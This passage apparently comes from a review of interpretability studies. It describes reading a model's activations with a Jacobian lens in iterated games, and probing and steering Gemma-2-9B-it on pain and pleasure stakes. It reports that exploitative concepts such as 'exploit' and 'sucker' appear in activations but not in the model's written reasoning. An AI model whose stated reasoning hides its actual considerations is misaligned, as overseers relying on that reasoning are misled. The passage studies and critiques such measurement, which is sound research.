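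The model's activations contained ideas that its written reasoning left out. The researchers read the activations with a Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it translates activations into words, but it first estimates how a change in an early layer affects the final one, to account for differences in how layers store information. In one game against tit-for-tat, words such as "exploit" appeared in the readings 605 tokens before the model wrote them. In 97% of rounds, a group of words including "selfish", "vulnerable" and "sucker" appeared in the readings but not in the written reasoning.

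Some readings varied sensibly with the co-player. Words about exploitation appeared in 25% of the reasoning segments about the random player and 23% of those about always-cooperate, but only 14% of those about always-defect. Words about punishment were more common against the two strategies that retaliate than against the two that never change, but they were most common against the random player, which doesn't retaliate.

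The researchers suggest that these unspoken ideas inform the model's decisions, but they did not test this by changing activations. The lens lists twenty words for every token, so it can easily pick up associations that the text evokes but that don't affect the decision. None of the seven groups of words they tracked concerned the size of a payoff, and the payoffs were the same in every game. The study therefore meets none of the demands for showing that the network represents payoffs.

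### Probing the size of a stake

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) came closer to measuring payoff size, though in a choice with only one player. Gemma-2-9B-it was told to pick 1, 2 or 3 and to maximise its points, which equalled the number it picked. Some prompts added that picking 3 would cause pain, and others attached pleasure to a choice. They gave the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, such as "very mild" or "excruciating" for pain. The model picked 3 without these additions but almost always avoided it when the prompt said it would cause pain.

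Linear probes distinguished pain from pleasure perfectly, even in the earliest layers. This isn't surprising, since the prompts contain those words, and a simple count of words and word pairs already did fairly well. More interestingly, the best probes at the final token accounted for 80% of the variation in numerical intensity for pain and 83% for pleasure. The best probes at earlier tokens reached 81% and 87%.

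These figures may be too high, because Bianco and Shiller scored the probes on the same prompts they used to fit them. With only ten numerical intensities and thousands of numbers in each set of activations, a probe can easily learn the answers. The intensity is also written in the prompt, so the activations can contain it without any further processing. A stronger test would hold out some intensities, say 4 and 7, and check whether the probe places them correctly between the others.

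Bianco and Shiller then steered the model along the direction from pain to pleasure. Counting only the answers 2 and 3, the unsteered model gave 2 a probability of about 78%. At one layer, a very large push towards pleasure raised this to 90%, and an equally large push towards pain lowered it to 42%. Small pushes had no effect. Two layers earlier, pushing towards pleasure lowered the probability and pushing towards pain raised it. Replacing the activations with the average for pain or pleasure left the probability unchanged, and removing the direction lowered it only to about 75%.

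The model therefore seems to rely very little on this direction at that point. It may use the information elsewhere, since Bianco and Shiller examined only the first 16 of its 42 layers. They also steered between pain and pleasure rather than between mild and severe pain, so they didn't test whether the model uses its information about intensity. For the size of the stake, the study partly meets the first demand and doesn't address the other two.

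The task would need a small change to address them. A model that avoids all pain can choose without using the pain's intensity, so the experimenter would first have to find stakes at which the model accepts mild pain for the extra point but refuses severe pain. If the experimenter then raised the intensity in the model's activations while the prompt still described mild pain, the model should give up the point. This would be a one-player version of the edits to P described earlier.
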